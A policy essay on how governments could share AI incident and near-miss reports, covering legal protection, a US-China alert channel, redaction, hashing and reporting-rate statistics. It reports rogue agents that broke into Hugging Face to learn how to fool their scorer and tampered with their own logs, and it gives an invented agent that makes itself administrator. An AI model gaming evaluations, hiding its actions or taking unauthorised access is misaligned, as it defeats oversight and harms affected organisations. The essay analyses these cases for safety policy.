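Near-miss reporting is more often voluntary, and Wei and Heim describe a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit reports if the law protected those reports from disclosure in court. They may not act as they say, but their answer is consistent with the lawyers' advice to pilots.

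Wei and Heim add another reason to keep the regulator from running a voluntary system. A regulator may not want many reports, because they can suggest that it has been doing its job badly.

A neutral recipient is not enough to make companies take part, though. NASA also runs a system for American railways, modelled on the aviation one, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

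Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to disclose technical details, and AI companies have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes. Wei and Heim also worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency that works closely with an industry ends up serving it. These are reasonable predictions, but no government has tested them on AI. There are also far fewer frontier developers than railway companies, so a government would not have to persuade hundreds of firms.

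### Whether protection shields negligent companies

Immunity is harder to defend for some of the world's richest companies than for pilots. In a comment on Accascina's article, reader Justin Flores says lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the same bargain after the summer's break-ins. He adds that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports anything, whereas the public learned of the AI incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them.

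The second point is a little too strong, since Hugging Face and Reuters each exposed an incident before OpenAI did. But outsiders can see very little of what happens in a developer's tests, so a company with broad immunity could decide both what the public knew and whether anyone could punish it.

A government can answer much of this objection by requiring reports of serious incidents alongside the protected voluntary channel. American aviation already does this. The FAA states that reporting to NASA does not remove any existing duty to report, and the waiver does not cover accidents. In AI, the law could require companies to report deaths, serious damage, stolen model weights and break-ins like the one at the French firm. Companies would face penalties for failing to report, and reporting would not give them immunity for the event. Near misses, such as the hospital agent's blocked command,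 could go into the voluntary channel.

Some companies would try to describe a serious event as a near miss. The protection should therefore lapse if an event turns out to belong on the mandatory list and the company never reported it there.

The scope of the protection also matters. The FAA waives the penalty for the pilot's violation itself. A narrower rule would only stop prosecutors and claimants from using the report as evidence, so they could still pursue the same event with other evidence. Under such a rule, California could still have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack using Hugging Face's own records, but it could not have relied on OpenAI's voluntary reports of small cases.

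The narrower rule is a better place to start than full immunity, because lawmakers can widen a protection later more easily than they can take one back. Developers' lawyers would like it less, and it might bring in fewer reports.

Before a government shares records abroad, it should also check what its own companies must report. In 2025, Wei and Heim counted only China and the European Union as having adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. China's August 2023 rules require companies to tell the government about "illegal content" and to give users a way to report problems. A government that collects reports of illegal content may learn little about AI agents that escape from test environments.

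### Who could receive reports from abroad

The choice of recipient depends largely on which possible recipients could punish the sender, which could leak the report, and which have the technical staff to understand it.

| Recipient | Who could punish | Who could leak | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral government channel | The other government, through sanctions or product bans | Officials on either side | Depends on which agencies run it |
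| International secretariat | Member governments, though probably not the secretariat | Any member, or the secretariat | It would have to recruit them |
| Network of government AI institutes | Their governments, though usually not the institutes | Any member institute | Strong, where institutes already test models |
| Industry body | Competitors and customers | Any member company | Strong, but employed by competitors |
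| The public | Anyone, including courts and voters | Nothing is left to leak | Independent researchers, if they are interested |

A secretariat could treat all members alike and keep records for decades, as the IAEA does for nuclear incidents. The main obstacle to a secretariat is political. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the American position on 19 November. An administration this hostile to global rules might see a permanent body as the first step towards them, even though exchanging records would not regulate anyone. China seems more open to the idea. According to Wei and Heim, a 2025 Chinese action plan supported global sharing of information about threats but gave little detail on how.

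Existing organisations could do some of the work. Accascina suggests the OECD, which already monitors press reports of AI incidents, and the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel on AI. China does not belong to the OECD, but an exchange could still begin among OECD countries and expand later, as the nuclear exchange did when the IAEA opened it to others. The G20 includes both the United States and China but has no permanent structures, according to RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?* Its leaders could endorse an exchange, but another organisation would have to run it.

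Government AI institutes seem best suited to read reports first. Their staff test models themselves, so they can judge whether a fix addresses the cause of a failure. They can also challenge a doubtful report, as the UK's AI Security Institute did over Kimi K3. A network of institutes would help two rival countries only if both belonged to it and allowed their staff to talk.

An industry body can move faster than governments. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several frontier developers, says it was founded partly to set up trusted channels for sharing information. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop the US standards agency held on 14 May, describes the Forum's exchange, which covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. An incident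 in which an agent deletes patient records through an honest misunderstanding does not fit well into any of these categories.

The same slides distinguish continuous sharing of safety information from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority by a deadline, and from incident response, which means containing the damage. They state that the Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and they advise governments not to design sharing arrangements that trigger reporting duties by accident. The advice is sensible because companies would stop talking to each other if any conversation might start a 72-hour deadline. But keeping sharing separate from reporting also means a government can't expect the Forum to fill gaps in its official record.

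### A newer proposal from industry

In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system closer to ASRS. The Linux Foundation published the proposal as a draft for comment in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SAFE's sponsor is the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by the chipmaker Nvidia.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* lists the initiative's principles. Companies would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, promptly notify any affected organisation, and analyse the causes together. The working group could then publish tests and guidance, and no single company could control the group's findings. One security specialist told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part, because companies never publish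 cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails to get through.

The draft makes no promises like the FAA's. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the draft gives companies no formal legal protection when they disclose damaging details. The alliance expects them to take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms are used to sharing information about threats. A vice president at Nvidia told Axios that there had been very little pushback, but Nvidia leads the alliance, and firms that welcomed the draft in August may change their minds once their lawyers have read California's November complaint.

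Accascina objects that the proposal has no equivalent of NASA. Participating companies would form the core of the system, governments would observe without control, and no international public institution would be involved. He wants public bodies to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, but he does not want governments to run the system or read confidential reports. By default, reports would stay confidential and the lessons would be published, with narrow exceptions.

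This default would also suit an exchange between governments. If only a few officials see the reports, the sending government can give each partner a different account. A published summary would make this harder, and independent researchers could compare it with what they already knew.

Members of the public can also submit reports. In July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced a pilot called FLARE-AI in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. FLARE-AI lets anyone report a flaw or incident and sends the same report to everyone who needs it. They built it because people often report a flaw that affects many companies to only one of them. At launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

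### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have chosen a bilateral channel, at least for emergencies. On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's statement the following day was nearly identical, except that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

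In early November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would carry direct alerts about serious incidents involving either country's models, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on 12 November. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that China's public summary did not list these topics, and that no public document specified who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable, or what should happen after an alert.

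Two days later, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times (2026). Its report did not mention the incident channel, but official summaries leave out a great deal, so the leaders may still have discussed it. Bessent later said that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement mentioned that agreement either.

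As of late November, neither government appears to have published any triggers, staffing or rules for the channel. The G20 summit in Miami, planned for 14–15 December, is the next obvious occasion. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that some sources saw the summit mainly as a setting for another meeting between Trump and Xi. According to RMF24, Trump has since said that China will be represented in some way, without saying by whom.

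Specialists disagree about what the trigger should be. In an article by the American broadcaster VOA, the consultant Paul Triolo said one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the French firm had been Chinese, the break-in would have met Triolo's criterion but not Chan's.

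*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated two-page proposal, would have governments report an incident within 48 hours if an AI system caused death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a disruption of critical infrastructure lasting over an hour. The financial threshold seems low for a channel between two governments, given that a single AI-assisted scam has cost $25.6 million. The 48-hour limit also seems too long for emergencies. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a government that took the full 48 hours would have sent its warning when the attack was nearly over.

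### Turning an emergency line into routine sharing

Even a channel that worked perfectly for emergencies would carry no messages in a good year, so it would show very little about safety culture. Routine sharing would need several additions:

- a fixed timetable, perhaps every three months, on which each side reports even if it has nothing to disclose;
- a lower threshold that brings in near misses, including those from testing;
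- a common form that covers how each problem came to light and what the developer changed;
- technical staff on both sides who can ask each other questions;
- later updates on whether the repairs worked;
- a promise not to use the reports for sanctions, prosecutions or trade restrictions.

Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold. He suggested the technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions. He also thought that whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

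The two-page proposal would have a joint group of developers from both countries review the reports. Developers have the expertise, but they would be reading about their competitors' failures. Government institutes could do the same work with less temptation to exploit those failures.

Routine reports should go through a separate channel from the emergency line. Otherwise a quarterly report might be mistaken for an alarm, or a dispute over a report might close the line when it was most needed. China refused an American hotline call after the balloon incident in 2023, which shows that politics can interrupt even emergency contact. Engineers who exchange routine reports about permission checks may be able to keep doing so a little longer during such a dispute.

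The promise not to use the reports will be the hardest to make credible. A commitment from the US Treasury would not, by itself, bind California's attorney general. Whatever their governments promise, Chinese and American officials cannot forget what they have read when they decide whether to buy or ban a foreign product. Both sides will therefore begin by reporting events they can admit with little risk.

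The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described would be a modest place to start. Each side could bring the same number of near misses to every session, say three, and explain how its developers found and fixed them. Equal numbers should ease the fear of one-sided sharing that American officials had about the nuclear exchange. They would not show which country had more failures, but technical staff could still see what the other side's developers had noticed and how well they understood it.

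## Removing secret material without emptying the record

Before either country shares even a near-miss report, it will remove whatever foreigners should not see. This redaction is often justified, but the sensitive details are often the same ones that show whether a developer noticed a problem, understood it and fixed it.

### What a report can give away

An incident report explains how something went wrong, so it can also show readers how to make it happen again. If an agent got into a system through a flaw in a popular login service, and the service's maker has not fixed the flaw, a detailed report puts every other customer of that service at risk.

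Reports also reveal what models can do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* discloses that the main model behind the July attack was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. Rivals and foreign intelligence services learned from the report that the model existed and roughly how well it could hack.

Training and testing methods can leak in the same way. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI let some of the models reason at far greater length than its public products allow, and that they behaved worst on tasks that may have been impossible. Both facts help explain the attack, but competitors can also learn something from them about how OpenAI runs its tests.

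If the incident happened at a defence ministry, the report can show what the ministry is buying and how much it relies on those purchases. Even the line about how the problem was discovered may be dangerous. If an intelligence service learned of a break-in by reading another country's messages, the words "a government partner alerted us" could be enough to make that country change its codes.

### Security grounds and commercial grounds

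Redactions can protect a company from its competitors or a country from its adversaries. Commercial redactions typically cover training methods and customers' names, while national-security redactions typically cover intelligence sources, defence systems and abilities that an attacker could use. An unrepaired flaw can be redacted for both reasons.

Outsiders can check commercial secrecy claims more easily than security claims. A regulator or judge can read a trade secret in private and decide whether the claim is reasonable, and most AI trade secrets lose their value as newer models appear. A security claim usually comes from a government that the removed text may embarrass, very few people are allowed to read that text, and it can stay secret for decades.

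In the best-known American example, a US Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, citing military secrecy, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the Air Force declassified the report decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained very little about the secret equipment. In 2005 a court still declined to call the secrecy claim a fraud, because details of a military aircraft might have been sensitive at the time. Even with the full report available, people disagreed about whether the Air Force had withheld it to protect national security or to protect itself.

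AI incidents will raise the same problem. According to the Los Angeles Times, California alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". A description of those flaws could help an attacker, and it would also be evidence of negligence. A security officer and a lawyer would both remove it, and a foreign reader could not tell whether it was removed for security or to avoid liability.

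### What aviation and nuclear power leave out

The Chicago Convention, the treaty that Annex 13 belongs to, applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3 excludes state aircraft, including those in military, customs and police service. The Convention on Nuclear Safety also covers only civil power plants on land, so it leaves out submarine reactors and reactors that make material for weapons.

Nobody appears to have measured how these exclusions affect trust between countries, but they probably do little harm to trust in the civil records. The exclusions apply to every country and were known before any particular accident, so a country's missing report on a fighter jet gives others no reason to suspect that its airlines hide their mistakes.

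Withholding a report that other countries had a right to expect does more damage. In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people aboard. China led the investigation, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part because American companies had made the aircraft and its engines. Under Annex 13, the investigating country should issue a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise make a public statement on each anniversary. Four years after the crash, China had still published no final report, and its regulator had let a second anniversary in a row pass without an update, according to AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off*.

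The regulator refused a request for information in 2025, saying disclosure "may endanger national security and social stability", according to Live and Let's Fly, a travel blog. AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns* also covered the refusal. "Social stability" is a very broad ground, since almost any bad news might upset the public.

Some of the evidence came out anyway, because the NTSB had analysed the flight data recorder in its Washington laboratory and released the data in May 2026 in response to a public records request. The data show that both engines' fuel switches moved to cutoff while the aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet. Experts quoted in WTOP News' *Both engines shut off and cockpit struggle* (2026) think somebody moved the switches deliberately, and one thought the movements of the control wheel suggested a struggle. But the data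 do not establish who moved the switches or why. The flight data recorder lost power at 26,000 feet, and the NTSB left it to China to release the cockpit voice recording.

The delay probably did little harm to airlines that fly the 737, since the NTSB said it had found no safety issues, but it damaged the credibility of the Chinese investigators. Their agency had complained that speculation "gravely misled the public", as the journalist Casey Hall recalls, yet it published nothing that could end the speculation. The blog Live and Let's Fly compared the silence to China's handling of COVID-19. One blog is weak evidence of foreign opinion, but an official reading the next Chinese accident report could easily make the same connection.

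The problem extends beyond China. In March 2026, the head of the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, complained that many accident reports are late or incomplete and that some are never published, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Four years after deadly China Eastern plane crash, investigators offer no answers*.

The NTSB could release something because Annex 13 had given a second country a copy of the evidence. For AI incidents, a second copy exists only when the incident affected somebody outside the developer. Hugging Face was affected, and on 29 July it published a report with code and evidence from its own systems. OpenAI's report came out four weeks later, and Forlini found it noticeably less technical. If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, OpenAI would have held the only record.

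### Confidentiality rules in California and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law because the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Developers and members of the public file them through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

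California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Foreign governments are not on the list, so a California report would presumably have to go through the federal government to reach an international exchange.

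From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. A foreign reader might learn from it that developers reported four incidents, three of them involving internal use of a model, but not whether one developer had all four or whether anyone fixed anything. The law's thresholds are so high that the total may well be zero.

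SB 53 has a more useful rule for documents that developers must publish, such as their plans for managing catastrophic risk. A developer may redact them to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule does not cover incident reports, but an exchange could borrow it. The exchange should also ask a government official to confirm any national security claim, because SB 53 lets a private company decide what national security requires.

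In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. Article 55 extends this protection to incident reports and other information submitted by providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in other countries under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. A government that wants to receive European incident records should probably start by negotiating such an agreement.

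### One report in three versions

In an invented incident, a developer is testing an unreleased coding agent at a navy supply office when the agent gives itself access it should not have.

| Field | Full report | Lightly redacted | Heavily redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Tern 4, an unreleased coding agent | An unreleased coding agent | An AI system |
| Setting | Trial at the navy's supply office | Trial at a government office | Removed: national security |
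| Event began | 3 March, 09:10 | 3 March | January to March |
| Somebody noticed | 5 March, 14:00 | 5 March | January to March |
| How it came to light | Developer's monitor, which looks for new administrator accounts every two days | Developer's own monitoring | Removed: cybersecurity |
| What happened | Agent used a flaw in the Gatepost login service to make itself an administrator, then opened 212 supply files | Agent used a flaw in a login service to make itself an administrator, then opened files without permission | Agent gained unauthorised access |
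| Harm | None found | None found | None found |
| Safeguards | Login check failed; block on outgoing traffic held | Login check failed; block on outgoing traffic held | Removed: cybersecurity |
| Cause | Final training stage, with 40,000 simulated office tasks, rewarded finished work and never penalised bypassing a check; staff saw this in a January test | Training rewarded finished work and never penalised bypassing a check; staff saw this in a January test | Removed: trade secret |
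| Repair | Gatepost's maker fixed the flaw on 20 March; developer added a penalty in training and ran 500 repeat tests; agent tried to bypass a check in two and failed both times | Maker fixed the flaw on 20 March; developer changed the training and ran 500 repeat tests; agent tried to bypass a check in two and failed both times | Corrective action complete |

A foreign reader can learn from the lightly redacted version that the developer found the problem itself after about two days. The full report is more precise by a few hours and includes the monitor's timetable, which would mostly interest an attacker. A reader of the heavily redacted version can't tell whether the problem went unnoticed for a minute or for almost three months, or whether the developer, the navy or a journalist found it.

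The lightly redacted version's account of the cause is quite damaging, because it shows that staff had seen the agent's habit in January and the trial went ahead anyway. The heavily redacted version omits this along with the training method, although only the training method is a trade secret.

The light version also describes the repair and its limits. Somebody closed the hole in the login service 15 days after the developer noticed the break-in. The agent still tried to get around a check in two of 500 tests, so the customer's safety depends on the checks. The phrase "corrective action complete" could describe the same work or a single blocked command.

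Light redaction can also mislead. If an official deleted only the words "staff saw this in a January test", the report would still look open and detailed, and the developer would seem competent. A reader is unlikely to mistake the heavily redacted version for a full account.

An exchange could keep redaction from emptying a record by requiring a few coded answers that nobody may remove. Codes can convey a lot about an event. *The IAEA Incident Reporting System for Research Reactors*, a presentation by Hardesty, the American national coordinator, describes one event mainly through a list of codes. They indicate that temperature-monitoring equipment in a shutdown system failed, that something had not been built to its design, that the problem was recurring, and that the cause was partly unknown. The list does not identify the reactor or its country.

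For AI, the compulsory codes could cover who found the problem, how many days it went unnoticed, whether staff already knew of the weakness, and whether anyone had tested the fix. A government could still give false answers, but it could no longer hide these facts just by cutting a sentence.

### Rules that limit redaction

Governments should redact individual fields, never whole events. Even from the heavily redacted version in the table, a reader can learn that an agent gained unauthorised access and that the developer found no harm. If the existence of an event is itself secret, the sender could still enter a number, the quarter and the reason for withholding the rest.

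The easiest way to omit a whole event from the record is to decide that it does not belong there, as OpenAI did with the German wiki. A redaction rule therefore helps only if the list of reportable events is good.

The sender should also mark every removal and give the reason for it. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the prompt that its researchers gave the agents before the Hugging Face attack. The prompt's wording could help explain the cause, because it might have encouraged the agents to succeed by any means. She knew to look for it because the test comes with standard prompts, but most readers would not have noticed the omission.

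Labels let a reader look for patterns. A country that removes the cause from three of its 30 reports is plausibly protecting three secrets. If it removes the cause from 27, it may be hiding how little its developers understand, although there might be an innocent explanation if its companies do mostly defence work.

### Waiting for a repair

People who find a security flaw in someone else's software usually tell its maker privately and wait before publishing. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company does this for flaws it finds in other organisations' products. An incident exchange could do the same, provided it delays only the description of the flaw and immediately releases the dates, the harm and how the problem was discovered.

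The delay also needs a limit, perhaps 90 days, with an extension only if the sender explains why. Otherwise, the developers slowest to fix problems would keep their records secret the longest.

This remedy works better for software than for a model's behaviour. A developer may never completely remove an agent's tendency to get around checks, so requiring a full repair first could delay the report for ever. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment allows the company to publish before it has fully solved a problem. The Indian Express adds that it can publish even before it has investigated. Publishing early seems right when outsiders could not exploit the behaviour. Models with public weights are a harder case because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so a weakness in them may remain exploitable however long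 the exchange waits.

### A reviewer who sees everything

An independent reviewer with permission to read the full report can tell others whether the missing parts matter. OpenAI allowed something close to this after the Hugging Face attack. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

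The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, according to Forlini, and this access let them correct a common account of the motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many press reports had said that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but they could already produce answers.

But OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July, and the activity that led to the attack began in May. Reviewers who cannot choose the period may truthfully report that nothing important is missing from it, even when important events happened earlier.

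The main difficulty between governments is finding a reviewer both accept. Countries rarely let foreigners read their military secrets, so the reader abroad would have to trust a reviewer the sending government had picked. Commercial material is easier to handle because an expert from a third country could review it under a confidentiality agreement. In either case, the reviewer could answer a few fixed questions, such as whether the removed text would change a reader's view of the cause. If the answer were "yes", the reader would learn very little about the removed text but would know not to rely on the report's account of the cause.

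### Cryptographic fingerprints

A sender might also change the full report after sharing the redacted one, for example once a lawsuit begins. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, makes such a change detectable.

The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. A common method, SHA-256, produces a string usually written as 64 characters, however long the document is. Anyone who runs the calculation on the same file gets the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same fingerprint.

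The developer would calculate the fingerprint of the full report and lodge it with the exchange, which would record the date and give copies of the fingerprint to all members. The full report would stay in the developer's country. Years later, the government might release the report or show it to a reviewer, who would repeat the calculation. If the two fingerprints matched, the text would be unchanged since the developer lodged the original fingerprint.

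With this simple version, if the sender removed only the customer's name, a reader could recover the name by trying every government office and calculating the fingerprint each time until one matched. To prevent this, the developer should add a long random number to the full report before calculating the fingerprint, and keep the number secret until the report's release.

A separate fingerprint for each field, each with its own random number, would be more flexible, because a government could release the cause after a year and still withhold the customer's name. Readers could check the released field only if they received its exact original wording, so a softened summary would fail the check.

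The exchange would also need to accept only one original report per event and store corrections beside it. Otherwise a developer could file a frank version and a flattering one, and later present whichever suited it.

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody changed the text, but not that the text was true. Similarly, the Legislative Counsel attests at the end of California's official copy of SB 53 that nobody has altered the document since its release, but this does not show whether the law's statements about AI are correct.

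A fingerprint can't show that a report was accurate to begin with, and AI agents make this a practical problem. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. If an engineer had copied a falsified log into the incident report, the report would still have matched its fingerprint. A fingerprint also doesn't help if the developer deletes the full report, so the exchange would need a retention rule like California's.

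### What military secrecy puts out of reach

Treaties can exclude military aircraft fairly cleanly because a fighter jet is a different machine from an airliner. Military and civilian AI are not so clearly divided, since a navy and a hospital may use the same model. Existing laws still leave out much government use. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

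If the navy in the example found that its agent bypasses checks, the hospital's copy would probably have the same flaw. Governments could promise to report such flaws as they appear in the civilian product, without saying where they found them, and this would help the hospital. But one government could not tell whether another had kept the promise, because it would have to know about the secret event to notice a missing report.

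None of the remedies above solves this. A fingerprint works only if somebody files a report, and a reviewer can examine only disclosed events. A government could announce each year how many military events it had left out, but no outsider could check the number. Developers might also run their riskiest tests under defence contracts to avoid reporting them.

Civilian reports also contain very little about how armed forces respond when a system goes wrong, such as whether a commander stops using it or orders the crew to carry on. For a government that fears a war starting by mistake, those habits may matter more than anything a company does. An official reading a civilian record should treat military habits as unknown, however good or bad the developers look.

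## Comparing records from different countries

Suppose two countries of similar size send an exchange their first yearly records. Country A's record lists eight events and Country B's lists two. An official in a third country sees only the last row of this table, which isn't enough to conclude that B's developers are four times safer.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Events that occurred | 10 | 30 |
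| Share that developers detected | 80% | 20% |
| Share of detected events that the country shared | All | One third |
| Events in the record | 8 | 2 |

B had three times as many events as A. The counts mislead because they depend on the reporting rate as well as on what happened:

ratio of recorded events = ratio of actual events × ratio of reporting rates

Country A reports 80% of its events and country B reports about 7%, so A's reporting rate is 12 times B's. A had a third as many events as B, so it filed four times as many reports (1/3 × 12 = 4).

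An official comparing two countries' records can use the counts if she knows roughly how much reporting rates can differ. Suppose she is confident that no country reports its events at more than five times the rate of another. If one country's record lists ten times as many events as its neighbour's, she can infer that the country had at least twice as many. If it lists only four times as many, the country could have had fewer events than its neighbour.

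Comparing two countries' records requires more than a handful of events. Suppose incidents and near misses are equally likely in both countries, both report them equally well, and their records hold ten events in total. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about 11% of the time.

### Whether more reports mean better safety

Some people treat a long incident record as a good sign. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, where researchers can compare incident reports with death rates and staff surveys.

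In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital nursing units. Detected errors were more common in units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit, though she had expected better-led units to have fewer errors. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that some of the managers punished mistakes, and one nurse said she had been made to feel "like a two-year-old". Other managers discussed their own mistakes with their staff.

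Edmondson argues that the detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness may matter more. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003) retells the study by asking whether a patient would prefer a unit that reports a drug error once in 500 patient-days or one that reports ten times as many. The unit that reports more may be the better choice. But eight units is a small sample, and nobody could count the errors that went undetected. Although the study shows that a low count can come from fear, it doesn't show that the open units made fewer mistakes.

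Infection Control Today describes a study of 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals. According to Relias Media's *Nurses speak up when they feel safe, study says*, teams whose managers backed up what they said about safety with what they did reported more errors and also made fewer treatment errors. Supporters of incident sharing hope for this pattern, but good management may have caused both results, without the extra reports themselves reducing errors.

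In 2003 England set up a national system to which hospital staff report anything that harmed a patient or could have done. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) examined 18 months of reports from all the country's acute hospitals. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better results on safety culture in the national staff survey and better risk-management ratings from the body that handles legal claims, but they did not have lower death rates. The link with the staff survey is partly circular, because some of the survey's questions were about incident reporting.

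The National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), which ran the system, cited research finding that organisations with high and consistent reporting were more likely to show other features of a stronger safety culture (NPSA, 2009). In March 2009 it began publishing a summary of each organisation's reports.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea again with 5.9 million reports filed over ten years by 148 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run English hospitals. It compared the trusts using data from 2011, when the median trust filed 5.87 reports for every 100 admissions. The correlation between a trust's reporting rate and its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were, was −0.01. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no link.) Reporting rates had no significant link with patient satisfaction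 either.

Reporting rates were correlated with how trusts treated their staff. Trusts reported more if staff said their employer encouraged reporting (0.26) and told them what had changed as a result (0.20), and less if staff said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak, but they are in the same direction as Edmondson's findings. The survey also asked staff whether they had seen an incident in the past month and whether they had reported one. Reporting rates rose slightly with the share who had reported an incident, but had no significant link with the share who had seen one.

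Howell and colleagues conclude that nobody should use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety. The English regulator was already doing so. In their summary, Howell and colleagues also say that trusts with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but neither of the two analyses in their tables shows a significant link.

The lack of a link with death rates is not conclusive. Overall death rates are a poor measure of safety because they are only weakly related to the share of deaths that better care would have avoided. The reports are also very incomplete. An earlier study of patients' case notes found that the English system picked up only 5% of the errors that caused harm. American investigators found that US hospitals captured 14% of the harm to patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme. The two studies counted different things, but they suggest that reporting rates can differ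 nearly threefold even between rich countries with established systems.

Airlines are a harder test, because a fatal crash is almost impossible to hide. Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, compared major American airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. If minor events predicted fatal ones, airlines with more minor events should have had a higher death risk, and the correlations in this table, from Barnett (1997), should be positive.

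| Events counted | Correlation with passengers' death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Accidents and incidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so the airlines with more recorded events were, if anything, safer. Leaving out the minor events made the measure worse. But there were few major airlines and very few fatal crashes, and even with 15 airlines, a correlation of −0.34 could easily arise by chance. The cautious conclusion is that counts of lesser events did not help passengers pick a safe airline.

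A high reporting rate in AI records is modest evidence that staff feel able to report. Nothing in the hospital or airline evidence suggests that a high rate means either less harm or more harm is occurring.

### What counts as one event

Incident counts from two countries are comparable only if both countries count in the same way. Sidhu and colleagues list several unsolved problems with counting, including when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments.

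Suppose an update to a model makes file-tidying agents ignore an instruction to leave patient records alone. The agents try to delete records at 40 hospitals and succeed at three. One country might accurately report this as a single flaw, another as three incidents and 37 near misses, and a third as several thousand attempted deletions.

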